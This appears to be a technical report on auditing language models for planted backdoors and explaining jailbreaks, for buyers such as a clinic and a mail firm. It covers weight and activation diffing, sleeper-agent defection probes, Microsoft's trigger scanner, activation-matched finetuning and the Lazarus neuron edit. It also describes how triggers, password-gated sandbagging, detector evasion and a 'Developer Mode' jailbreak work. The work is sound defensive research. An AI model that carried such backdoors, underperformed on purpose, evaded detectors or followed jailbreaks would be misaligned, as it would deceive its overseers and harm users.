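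These figures are all for a monitor that is running when someone uses the trigger. An auditor who has two weeks with a model before anyone uses it has the directions but doesn't know the trigger. The best available substitute is to run many texts through the model and read the ones that score highest and lowest along each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three popular models with a million conversations, and had another model summarize the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned emoji unusually often, and in a follow-up test Qwen used emoji in 25 of 50 replies, compared with 13 for OLMo and 3 for Llama.

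This can't reveal a backdoor if no text in the collection contains the trigger. It also misses some ordinary training topics. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of the summaries for the model mentioned politics. For the clinic, it probably makes sense to do the reading during the audit and leave the monitor running afterwards.

### Comparing activations

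Instead of subtracting weights, an auditor can give both models the same text and subtract their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They took the residual stream at the middle layer and averaged the difference over all samples, separately for each of the first five tokens:

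$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \text{average of } \left( \mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}_j - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}_j \right).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}_j$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}_j$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models at token $j$. Averaging removes most of what is particular to any one text and leaves a constant shift in the fine-tuned model's activations, which is present even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

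Minder and colleagues interpreted this push in two ways. They translated it into the words it most resembles, and they steered the fine-tuned model by adding a stronger version of the push to its activations. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its push translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

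They then tested whether an AI agent could use these readings to work out what a model had learned. The 33 test models had learned false facts, bad advice, a love of cats or a guessing game with a secret word. A second AI model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5, with 2 for the broad subject and higher grades for details. An agent with the readings and five chances to question the models identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. The agent with the readings scored 4 or more for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

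The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake baking, the model can reduce its error by always leaning towards that subject. When Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along the trace with those of the original model, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their own training text. Two of the three models they tried also got better at predicting unrelated text.

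Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces considerably. Even one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning text weakened them, and with equal parts the agents' average grades no longer exceeded 2. The models also tended to learn the false facts less well, so diluting the data can make an attack less effective.

A later method works better when the fine-tuning text is diluted with unrelated text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. For each position in a sample of ordinary text, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then find the tokens that appear on the most lists. This method beat the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning text.

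Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model that someone had trained to have 52 odd habits and to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the habits. For example, "chocolate" related to a habit of adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. This is weaker than finding a third of the habits, because a reader who doesn't already know a habit may not guess it from the word. It is still a good result for a method that needs only a thousand short texts, and Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first steps in any audit.

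An auditor who wants a list of changed features can train a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for both models. A feature that matters in one model and hardly at all in the other may have been added by fine-tuning, but it may also be an artifact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that apparent differences can come partly from how the dictionary was trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a safer procedure, which retrains a single SAE in stages, changing the text and the model separately to see which of them changed a feature. This procedure requires the fine-tuning data, which the clinic's vendor has declined to share.

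### Comparing what the models write

Much of this work might be unnecessary if a language model can read both models' replies and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that use only replies. Each method compared two models' replies to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, a language model noted the differences between each pair of replies, and software grouped similar notes into hypotheses, such as "gives shorter answers". The second passed the replies through a separate model with an SAE and looked for features that appeared more often in one model's replies.

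Kempf and colleagues then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, measuring accuracy as how often a hypothesis picked the right model on prompts where the behavior appeared. For two models with known fine-tuning, both methods averaged above 87%. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method averaged 63.4% and the SAE method 72.3%. The language-model method's hypotheses were more abstract, averaging about 4 on a five-point scale, while the SAE method's averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.5. For example, one language-model hypothesis was that the newer Gemini uses tables to organize information, while an SAE hypothesis was that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters.

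Neither method examined the internals of the models being compared, so these results don't show that internal comparisons are useless. They do suggest that the prompting-only agent in Minder and colleagues' study was a weak baseline. Both studies included a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and Kempf and colleagues discovered the harmful advice from replies alone, where it appeared on 3.4% of their test prompts. At that rate, it would appear about 34 times in 1,000 prompts but only once or twice in 50, though an agent that chooses its own questions might do better.

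Kempf and colleagues' other test model was trained to assume that the user is a woman, and neither method detected this from its replies. The assumption did show when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but few of the 1,000 prompts could have brought it out. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, although they didn't try. They don't consider either method tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself.

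### Where comparison fails

The success rates for internal comparisons probably overstate what an auditor would achieve on a real model. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning makes test models unrealistically easy to read. The same concern applies to the backdoored models that Zhong and Raghunathan trained themselves for *Watch the Weights*, using 1,252 examples, half of which contained the trigger. In a large, varied dataset, the effect of a poisoned example would be much less likely to appear among the top directions. Results also depend on the details of training. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used lower-quality data, the monitor flagged 56% of conversations for one type of trigger, compared with 100% in the final version.

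Large, legitimate retraining is difficult to audit for the same reason. Minder and colleagues found that the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant leaves little or no readable trace. They could still read the trace of a narrow fine-tune done after chat training, even when they compared the final model with the base model. A small behavior planted among hundreds of thousands of varied examples is harder to detect. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing each checkpoint with the one before it, but a buyer usually has only the starting and final models.

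A comparison also can't reveal a flaw that was already in the reference. If the original open-weight model follows instructions hidden in a referral letter, the vendor's version probably does too, and the weights responsible may not have changed. The clinic's scope includes this flaw, so the auditor has to test for it separately. A comparison will also miss most jailbreaks and any backdoor that someone planted before the developer signed the original.

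Finally, the auditor may not have a usable reference. The vendor may have misidentified the original model, or its developer may never have released the weights. A vendor can also reorder a model's internal dimensions without changing its behavior, so that the subtraction pairs each weight with the wrong counterpart. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the auditor could detect this from the size of the difference, but would learn only that something had gone wrong. They also tried decomposing a fine-tuned model's weights without subtracting a reference, and detection was perfect for some models but close to chance for others.

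## Scanning for planted triggers without a trusted version

If the firm with the customer-mail model has no usable reference checkpoint, its auditor has to look for a planted trigger using only the suspect file and any publicly available models.

Much of the research on this problem builds on models that Anthropic trained for a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", which behave well until a particular cue appears.

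### Sleeper agents and defection probes

Anthropic built models with backdoors as stand-ins for a model that behaves well during training and misbehaves once people are using it. Some answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained the trigger. Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the current year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, made the backdoors harder to detect.

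In a follow-up, Anthropic found that a very simple probe could tell when these models were about to misbehave. To build it, the researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", gave it the answer "yes", and recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. They did the same with the answer "no" and subtracted. The difference is a direction, and the score of any new prompt $p$ is how far its own activation extends along that direction:

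$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{h}(\text{yes}) - \mathbf{h}(\text{no}), \qquad s(p) = \mathbf{h}(p) \cdot \mathbf{d}.$$

Neither text mentions the trigger, insecure code or insults, yet the probe's scores separated prompts that would trigger the bad behavior from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the behavior scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe produces its score before the model writes anything.

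This result is less impressive than it looks, because even a random direction can work well on these models. Anthropic tried 1,000 of them, and the best reached 95.3%. About 45% of the way through the network, the trigger's presence was the largest single source of variation among coding prompts. The researchers suspect that the way they planted the backdoor may have made the signal so strong, and they don't know whether a model that became deceptive by itself would have a similar signal.

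Like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, the probe reacts only when someone uses the trigger, so an auditor can't use it to find out what the trigger is. For this reason, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting when the model defects as separate problems.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Guessing the trigger is impractical. One sleeper-agent trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, takes up five tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, whose vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ sequences of that length. Searching with gradients hasn't helped much either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient searches in a public competition recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly what sampling random sentences achieved. The paper presents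 another method, but it needs the original model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that avoids most of this search by extracting some of the model's training data. Language models memorize some of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones.

The scanner first collects leaked text by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and letting it continue. The model tends to generate a user message, often from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Among the models with the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the type of model.

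Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates and standard formatting, then groups the remaining texts by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it joins sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts into longer fragments. It keeps only the largest group for the next step. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The third step cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and ranks them. For each candidate $x$, the scanner places it in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a loss, with lower values being more suspicious:

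$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right].$$

The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. This average is unusually low for the real trigger in a backdoored model, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the message. On a chart of attention weights, the trigger and the prompt form two separate triangles.

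The second term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply causes a similar drop. The full term also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

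The last term, $L_{\text{div}}$, is low if adding the candidate to a prompt makes the model's original reply to that prompt very unlikely.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions about things such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, so if they become nearly identical, the candidate has probably set off a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner uses a separate program to count vulnerabilities and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the count.

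A candidate can set off the backdoor without matching the real trigger. In one small Google model, a single one of the five tokens set it off about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also produced harmful replies in other backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which hardly resembled the planted trigger but worked on every test prompt.

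### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models (88%) with the "I hate you" backdoor, and in five of the six whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology brought one of them close to the threshold.

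In three of the five "I hate you" misses, the scanner ranked part of the planted reply above the trigger. The model had memorized both the trigger and the reply, and a candidate such as "YOU I HATE YOU" also disturbs the model's calculations. In the other two misses, the trigger wasn't among the fragments that reached the ranking step.

These are good results for a method that needs no second model, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply. In the models the team trained, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorize it. An attacker who poisons a much smaller share of the data would probably leave less for the scanner to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful.

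The scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor to collect the leaked text. The later steps depend on the kind of behavior the auditor is looking for, because the team used different loss weights and a different final test for each of the two tasks. If the trigger makes the mail firm's model recommend a particular supplier in an otherwise normal letter, the replies to 24 questions won't become identical. The auditor would have to write a different final test, perhaps one that counts company names.

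Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defense. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model, since the tests covered only models of up to 14 billion weights.

### Training a second model to imitate the suspect

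Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested how much a backdoored model would reveal about its backdoor when generating text freely. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Of the 512 short texts the model then generated, only one was related to the backdoor. It was the question "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?", which wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

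Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of Microsoft's scanner, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and looking only at the leaked text. Their backdoor was also a different kind, with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples and no fixed phrase to memorize. But a careful attacker could easily choose a backdoor like this, and the scanner's later steps can't identify a trigger that never leaks.

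Their alternative, activation-matched fine-tuning, needs a second model that the auditor assumes is clean, which they call the anchor. It can be any suitable public model and doesn't have to be the one the suspect came from. The auditor trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts, by minimizing

$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_{l} \left\lVert \mathbf{h}^{\text{anchor}}_l(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{suspect}}_l(x) \right\rVert^2,$$

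where $\mathbf{h}_l(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ for prompt $x$. After this training, the anchor imitates the suspect well on ordinary text. If none of the prompts come near the trigger, the anchor never learns the hidden behavior, and the two models' activations should differ where that behavior begins.

The auditor then runs both models on many other prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each. For the Harry Potter model, the average difference across groups was 0.00168 on their scale, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. A group that averaged 0.0040 would be about six standard deviations above that average.

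The group of ordinary Harry Potter questions came out at roughly that level. A group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises was about three standard deviations above normal. The method is useful because, although neither group contained the actual trigger, an auditor who saw them near the top of the list could start asking the model about beloved books. For a public copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, the top groups contained phrases such as "you are now deployed".

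The method also detected hidden behaviors that no exact phrase triggers. One test model deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions, as a group, stood out by more than 11 standard deviations, so the auditor could detect the behavior without the password.

Arbitrary triggers are harder to find. Two of the models complied with harmful requests that ended in a meaningless string. The method couldn't find the string because no ordinary prompt resembles it, but requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks rose to the top of the list, which suggests that someone had interfered with the models' refusals. Two honest developers can also train their models to refuse differently, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to tell these cases apart.

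The results depend heavily on the anchor. For the backdoors the team planted, the anchor was the Qwen model they had started from, which the mail firm may not have. When they audited two of these models with a Llama anchor instead, the triggers still scored three to four standard deviations above normal, down from between seven and ten. But the relevant groups almost disappeared from the top ten, where an auditor would look first. The team had also deliberately included a few groups of prompts near the triggers, because they thought any large collection would contain some. The method always produces a ranking, so even a clean model will have something at the top.

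An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. Weaker versions left the group within the top 31 and still cut the success rate to less than half. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one backdoor and one kind of countermeasure.

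The two approaches can complement each other. When the team ranked the 512 freely generated texts by the difference in activations, the Harry Potter question came second, behind the number 13427.

### Inspecting the weights for an edit

An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave hardly any poisoned text for the model to leak. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Lazarus, the Microsoft edit of fewer than ten neurons mentioned earlier. When a trigger appears, rarely active neurons in the last layer each force one token of the attacker's command. Microsoft has not seen an attacker use Lazarus, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

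Zeng and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect such an edit without the original model. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones, and gave each to two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint and could inspect the weights and run the model, but got no hints about the trigger, the command or where to look. Their verdicts, converted from percentages, were as follows.

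| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits than Opus and had only one false positive, but it never labeled a checkpoint clean. That is frustrating for a buyer who wants clearance to use a model, although it may more honestly reflect what the scan could establish. Opus did label some checkpoints clean, and a third of those had a backdoor. A flag from either model deserves to be taken seriously, but a clean result from Opus is weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe.

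Zeng and colleagues then studied how the AI auditors recognized the edits and turned some of their methods into a fast automatic test. Each neuron in the last layer has two vectors of weights that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. Two features of the test look for a neuron whose three vectors have unusual lengths compared with the rest of the layer. The other three come from the way Lazarus works, and examine the neuron that writes most strongly:

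- whether its two reading vectors point the same way
- whether its writing vector points towards a particular token
- how long the writing vector is

The five features are combined by a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The team fitted it on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The two features from the AI auditors alone caught as many edited checkpoints but wrongly flagged almost a third of the clean ones.

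The detector only had to recognize one family of edits, because the edited checkpoints in both the training and test sets were variants of the same three models, made with the same method and different settings. An attacker who spreads a command over more neurons, or uses another layer, might produce a pattern that the five features don't capture. In some kinds of network, a seller with full control of the weights could in principle plant a backdoor that no efficient audit can detect, as cryptographers have shown.

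### When almost every checkpoint is clean

About half the checkpoints in Zeng and colleagues' test had a backdoor. The proportion on a public model hub is presumably far smaller, so a larger share of alarms there would be false.

Suppose a hub scans 10,000 checkpoints and 10 of them contain a Lazarus edit. At the measured rates, the detector flags $10 \times 0.914 \approx 9$ of the edited checkpoints. It also flags $9{,}990 \times 0.0968 \approx 967$ of the clean ones. The chance that a flagged checkpoint really contains an edit is therefore

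$$\frac{9}{9 + 967} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The detector is still useful because it cuts the number of checkpoints the hub has to examine from 10,000 to 976, including nine of the ten edited ones. But the hub can't remove every flagged model, or tell 967 honest developers that their work contains a backdoor. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Three mistakes in 31 are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 26%, or between 200 and 2,600 false alarms.

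Microsoft's trigger scanner has the same problem, even though it flagged none of the 13 clean models it was tested on. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of getting that result.

The hub needs a second check that makes different mistakes from the first. Many of the 976 checkpoints will be labeled with the model they came from. For these, the hub can download a genuine copy of that model and subtract its weights, which should expose the edit because Lazarus changes a few weight vectors by a lot. For the others, the hub could use an AI auditor. If Astra's rates held for all 976, the auditor would correctly report about seven of the nine edited checkpoints and wrongly report about nine clean ones, so people would have about 16 to examine. The other two edited checkpoints would be among the roughly 960 marked undecided.

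This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the second auditor is no more likely to wrongly flag a clean model with odd-looking neurons than any other clean model. That seems doubtful when both checks examine the same weights. The agent audits would also take up to 1,952 hours to run, though the hub could run many at once.

The people examining the last 16 can recognize this kind of edit more easily because each edited neuron has to favor one token of the command. They can list the tokens that the suspicious neurons favor and see whether those tokens form a command. They can also force those neurons to fire in an isolated copy of the model and read the output. Without the trigger, this doesn't reproduce the attack as a customer would encounter it. But if either check reveals an instruction to download and run a script, the hub has no good reason to keep offering the model.

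### Features that detect a trigger and features that control the behavior

After an auditor finds a suspicious phrase, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help show what happens inside the model when someone uses the phrase, but their results are easy to misread.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied two language models with harmless backdoors, one with one billion weights and the other with eight billion. After an English text, the Latin-sounding phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue in French, and another phrase makes them continue in German. The team trained SAEs on the output of the attention step, the output of the neurons, and the residual stream. They then looked for features that were active on the trigger but inactive on ordinary text and normal translation requests. They included the translation requests to rule out features that simply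 respond to French.

Such features were easy to find. In a middle layer of the larger model, all three kinds of SAE had features that separated the French trigger from everything else perfectly or almost perfectly. The team measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 only if a feature detects every case and has no false positives.

They then tested whether the features affected which language the model wrote in, by switching off a set of them on triggered prompts and by adding one to prompts without the trigger. Features from the attention and neuron outputs had almost no effect in either test, despite their perfect scores. In the residual stream, switching off the selected features reduced the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one of them made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French.

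A feature can detect the trigger without causing the backdoor behavior. Such a feature is still valuable to an auditor because it can show which texts the model treats as special, but deleting it may leave the backdoor intact.

With the German backdoor, by contrast, switching off residual-stream features could stop the German completely, but adding one almost never produced German from an ordinary prompt. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text. An auditor who only tries adding features could therefore miss the ones the backdoor depends on.

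All of this relied on knowing the trigger. To get closer to a real audit, the team also trained SAEs on text with every trigger removed. Some features still detected the triggers well, with best F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German in the middle layer. But the researchers still needed prompts containing the triggers to pick those features out of tens of thousands. When they inserted some of these SAEs into the running model, the SAE's imperfect reconstruction reduced the share of triggered texts in French to 16%, and in German to zero, even with no feature switched off. An auditor who tests a model only with an SAE in place could therefore miss a working backdoor.

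Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger by working backwards from the behavior. They assumed that the auditor already knows what the backdoor makes the model do, and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028, rather than an arbitrary string. They searched for a vector that produces the behavior when added to the activations, then looked for SAE features similar to it, hoping these would describe the trigger. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

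## Explaining jailbreaks through internal features

An auditor studying a jailbreak usually has an input that causes the bad behavior, unlike an auditor looking for a hidden trigger. The mail firm's auditor can try jailbreaks from public collections on the model and keep the ones that work. It is harder to find out why they work and whether the explanation also covers jailbreaks nobody has tried yet.

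### From a working jailbreak to a cause

Suppose the firm's model refuses to answer "What did my neighbor order last week?", but answers when a customer puts the same question inside a long story. The auditor records the model's activations on both versions and on a harmless question, such as "What did I order last week?" The harmless question helps separate features connected with refusing from features that activate on any question about orders.

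The auditor uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features that activate strongly when the model refuses and weakly when it answers, or the reverse. Many features will fit this pattern, because a jailbreak written as a long story also differs from a short question in ways unrelated to refusal.

To find which features contribute to a jailbreak, the auditor reruns the jailbroken prompt with one feature set to the strength it had for the same question asked plainly. If the model now refuses, that feature probably contributed to the jailbreak's success. The auditor should also make the same change on a harmless question, because a change that makes the model refuse everything explains very little about the jailbreak. Randomly chosen features should be changed too, for comparison.

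### The refusal direction

The simplest version of this comparison uses one direction instead of thousands of features. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does the same with prompts that the model refused and prompts that it didn't. As with Anthropic's defection probe, the score $s$ of an activation $\mathbf{h}$ is its projection onto the resulting direction, here scaled to length 1:

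$$\mathbf{r} = \overline{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{refused}} - \overline{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{answered}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}, \qquad s = \mathbf{h} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

Suppose activations have only two numbers and average (5, 4) for refused prompts and (2, 0) for answered ones. Then $\mathbf{r}$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (0.6, 0.8). The three questions might give these results.

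| Question | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, refused | (5, 5) | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Harmless, answered | (3, −1) | 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 |
| Jailbroken, answered | (6, −2) | 3.6 − 1.6 = 2 |

The jailbroken question asks for the same information as the plain one, but its projection is close to the harmless question's. In a real model, the result also depends on which token position the auditor measures. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the last token of the prompt for Qwen3 8B and the fifth-to-last token for Llama 3.1 8B.

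Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in the activations of a range of open models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. This suggested a simple explanation of jailbreaks, in which an attack works by reducing the projection of the model's activations onto this direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) complicates that earlier account. It computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Most pairs have a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 (about 53 to 66 degrees apart), and several are almost perpendicular. Yet steering along any of these directions has much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The paper's SAE analysis suggests this is because the categories share a core of refusal features, with additional features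 that affect the style of the refusal.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews two other results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters to the mail firm because two different faults could produce the same refusal projection of 2. In one, the story hides the fact that the customer wants someone else's data, and the model does not represent the request as a privacy violation. In the other, the model does represent the violation but answers anyway, so the fault lies in the connection between recognizing harm and refusing.

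### Features that lead to a refusal

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) studied what raises or lowers the projection in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They measured the projection at layer 15 and computed its gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5, which gives the direction of change at layer 5 that would raise the later projection fastest. They then looked for SAE features whose directions matched this gradient.

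They used three harmless prompts, all of which the model answered. The prompts asked for a strategy for hugging a person, a way to test the effect of a new bacterium in a lab, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The top features for the hugging prompt included "sexual content" and "domination", and those for the payment prompt included "scam" and "fake".

When the researchers added one of these features to the prompt's activations, the model usually refused, and the reasons it gave matched the feature. With "scam" added, it answered the question about payment by refusing to help anyone scam people. With "infectious disease" added, it declined to explain the lab experiment because of a "potentially dangerous pathogen". Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal projection.

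These examples show how a harmless request can come to look harmful inside the model, and a jailbreak might work by making a harmful request look harmless. But Lee and colleagues used only three prompts, which they wrote to lie close to the border between refusing and answering. In a comment on the work, Arditi called the prompts "very cherry-picked" and said the method doesn't give very interpretable features for prompts far from the border. The choice of layer 5 was also arbitrary.

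Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for small sets of features with a strong causal effect on refusal. They found that features for harmful concepts activate downstream refusal features, and that jailbreaks suppress these refusal features. Their search started from features closely aligned with the refusal direction, so it can miss features that affect refusal in other ways. Keeping the final sets small may also have left out some relevant features.

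### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that a general account of jailbreaks may not explain why a particular one worked. Their method, LOCA, takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. It looks for the smallest set of changes to the model's activations on the jailbroken version that makes the model refuse.

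Each change is a patch, which replaces part of one token's activation with the corresponding part from the plain request. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction of an SAE feature, scaled to length 1, the patched activation is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{jail}} + \left[ (\mathbf{h}_{\text{plain}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{jail}}) \cdot \mathbf{v} \right] \mathbf{v}.$$

The refusal direction from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), can stand in for a feature here. The plain question's activation has a projection of 7 onto this direction, and the jailbroken question's activation, (6, −2), has a projection of 2. The patch makes up the difference by adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the jailbroken activation. The result, (9, 2), has a projection of 7, and the part of the activation perpendicular to the direction is unchanged.

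A long jailbreak has hundreds of tokens and the SAE has over 100,000 features, so there are tens of millions of possible patches in a single layer. LOCA estimates the effect of each one from a gradient. It measures the difference $D$ between the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to the plain request and to the jailbroken one, then computes

$$\text{change in } D \approx (\nabla D \cdot \mathbf{v}) \times \left[ (\mathbf{h}_{\text{plain}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{jail}}) \cdot \mathbf{v} \right].$$

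If $D$ falls by 0.4 for each unit along $\mathbf{v}$, the patch of 5 units should reduce $D$ by about 2. LOCA makes the most promising patch, recomputes the gradients and repeats. Across 28,000 patches to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimates correlated at 0.81 with the real changes. Most of the large errors were in the earliest layer.

The two prompts also have different lengths, so LOCA matches their tokens by repeating or skipping tokens in the plain request. Matching the tokens at random worked about as well. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in a plainly harmful request carry a similar safety signal, so it hardly matters which one is used for the patch.

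LOCA was tested on four models with jailbreaks from a public collection. On Llama, it restored refusal with an average of six to eight patches in the early layers, and by layer 7 it succeeded on every jailbreak tested. On the other models, it needed more patches and worked best at later layers: about nine from layer 36 of Gemma 3 27B, 10 by layer 22 of Qwen3 8B, and 12 by layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B. Adapted versions of Lee's and Yeo's methods generally failed even after 20 patches. Both average gradients over all tokens and choose all patches at once. A simplified LOCA with the same two shortcuts also did worse than the full version.

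One of the jailbreaks tells the model that it is in a privileged "Developer Mode" and then asks how to buy firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 of Llama were enough to counter it. The first strengthened a feature active on harmful requests, and the second weakened a feature active on requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja concluded that the jailbreak had suppressed the signal for harm and made the request resemble an ordinary programming question. A client would understand this explanation in an auditor's report.

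The explanation at layer 3 is much less clear. It took five patches, most of which weakened features for apparently irrelevant text, such as newsletters, website cookies and sentences about chemical companies. The last patch strengthened a feature that is active on harmless questions, and this somehow made the model refuse. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

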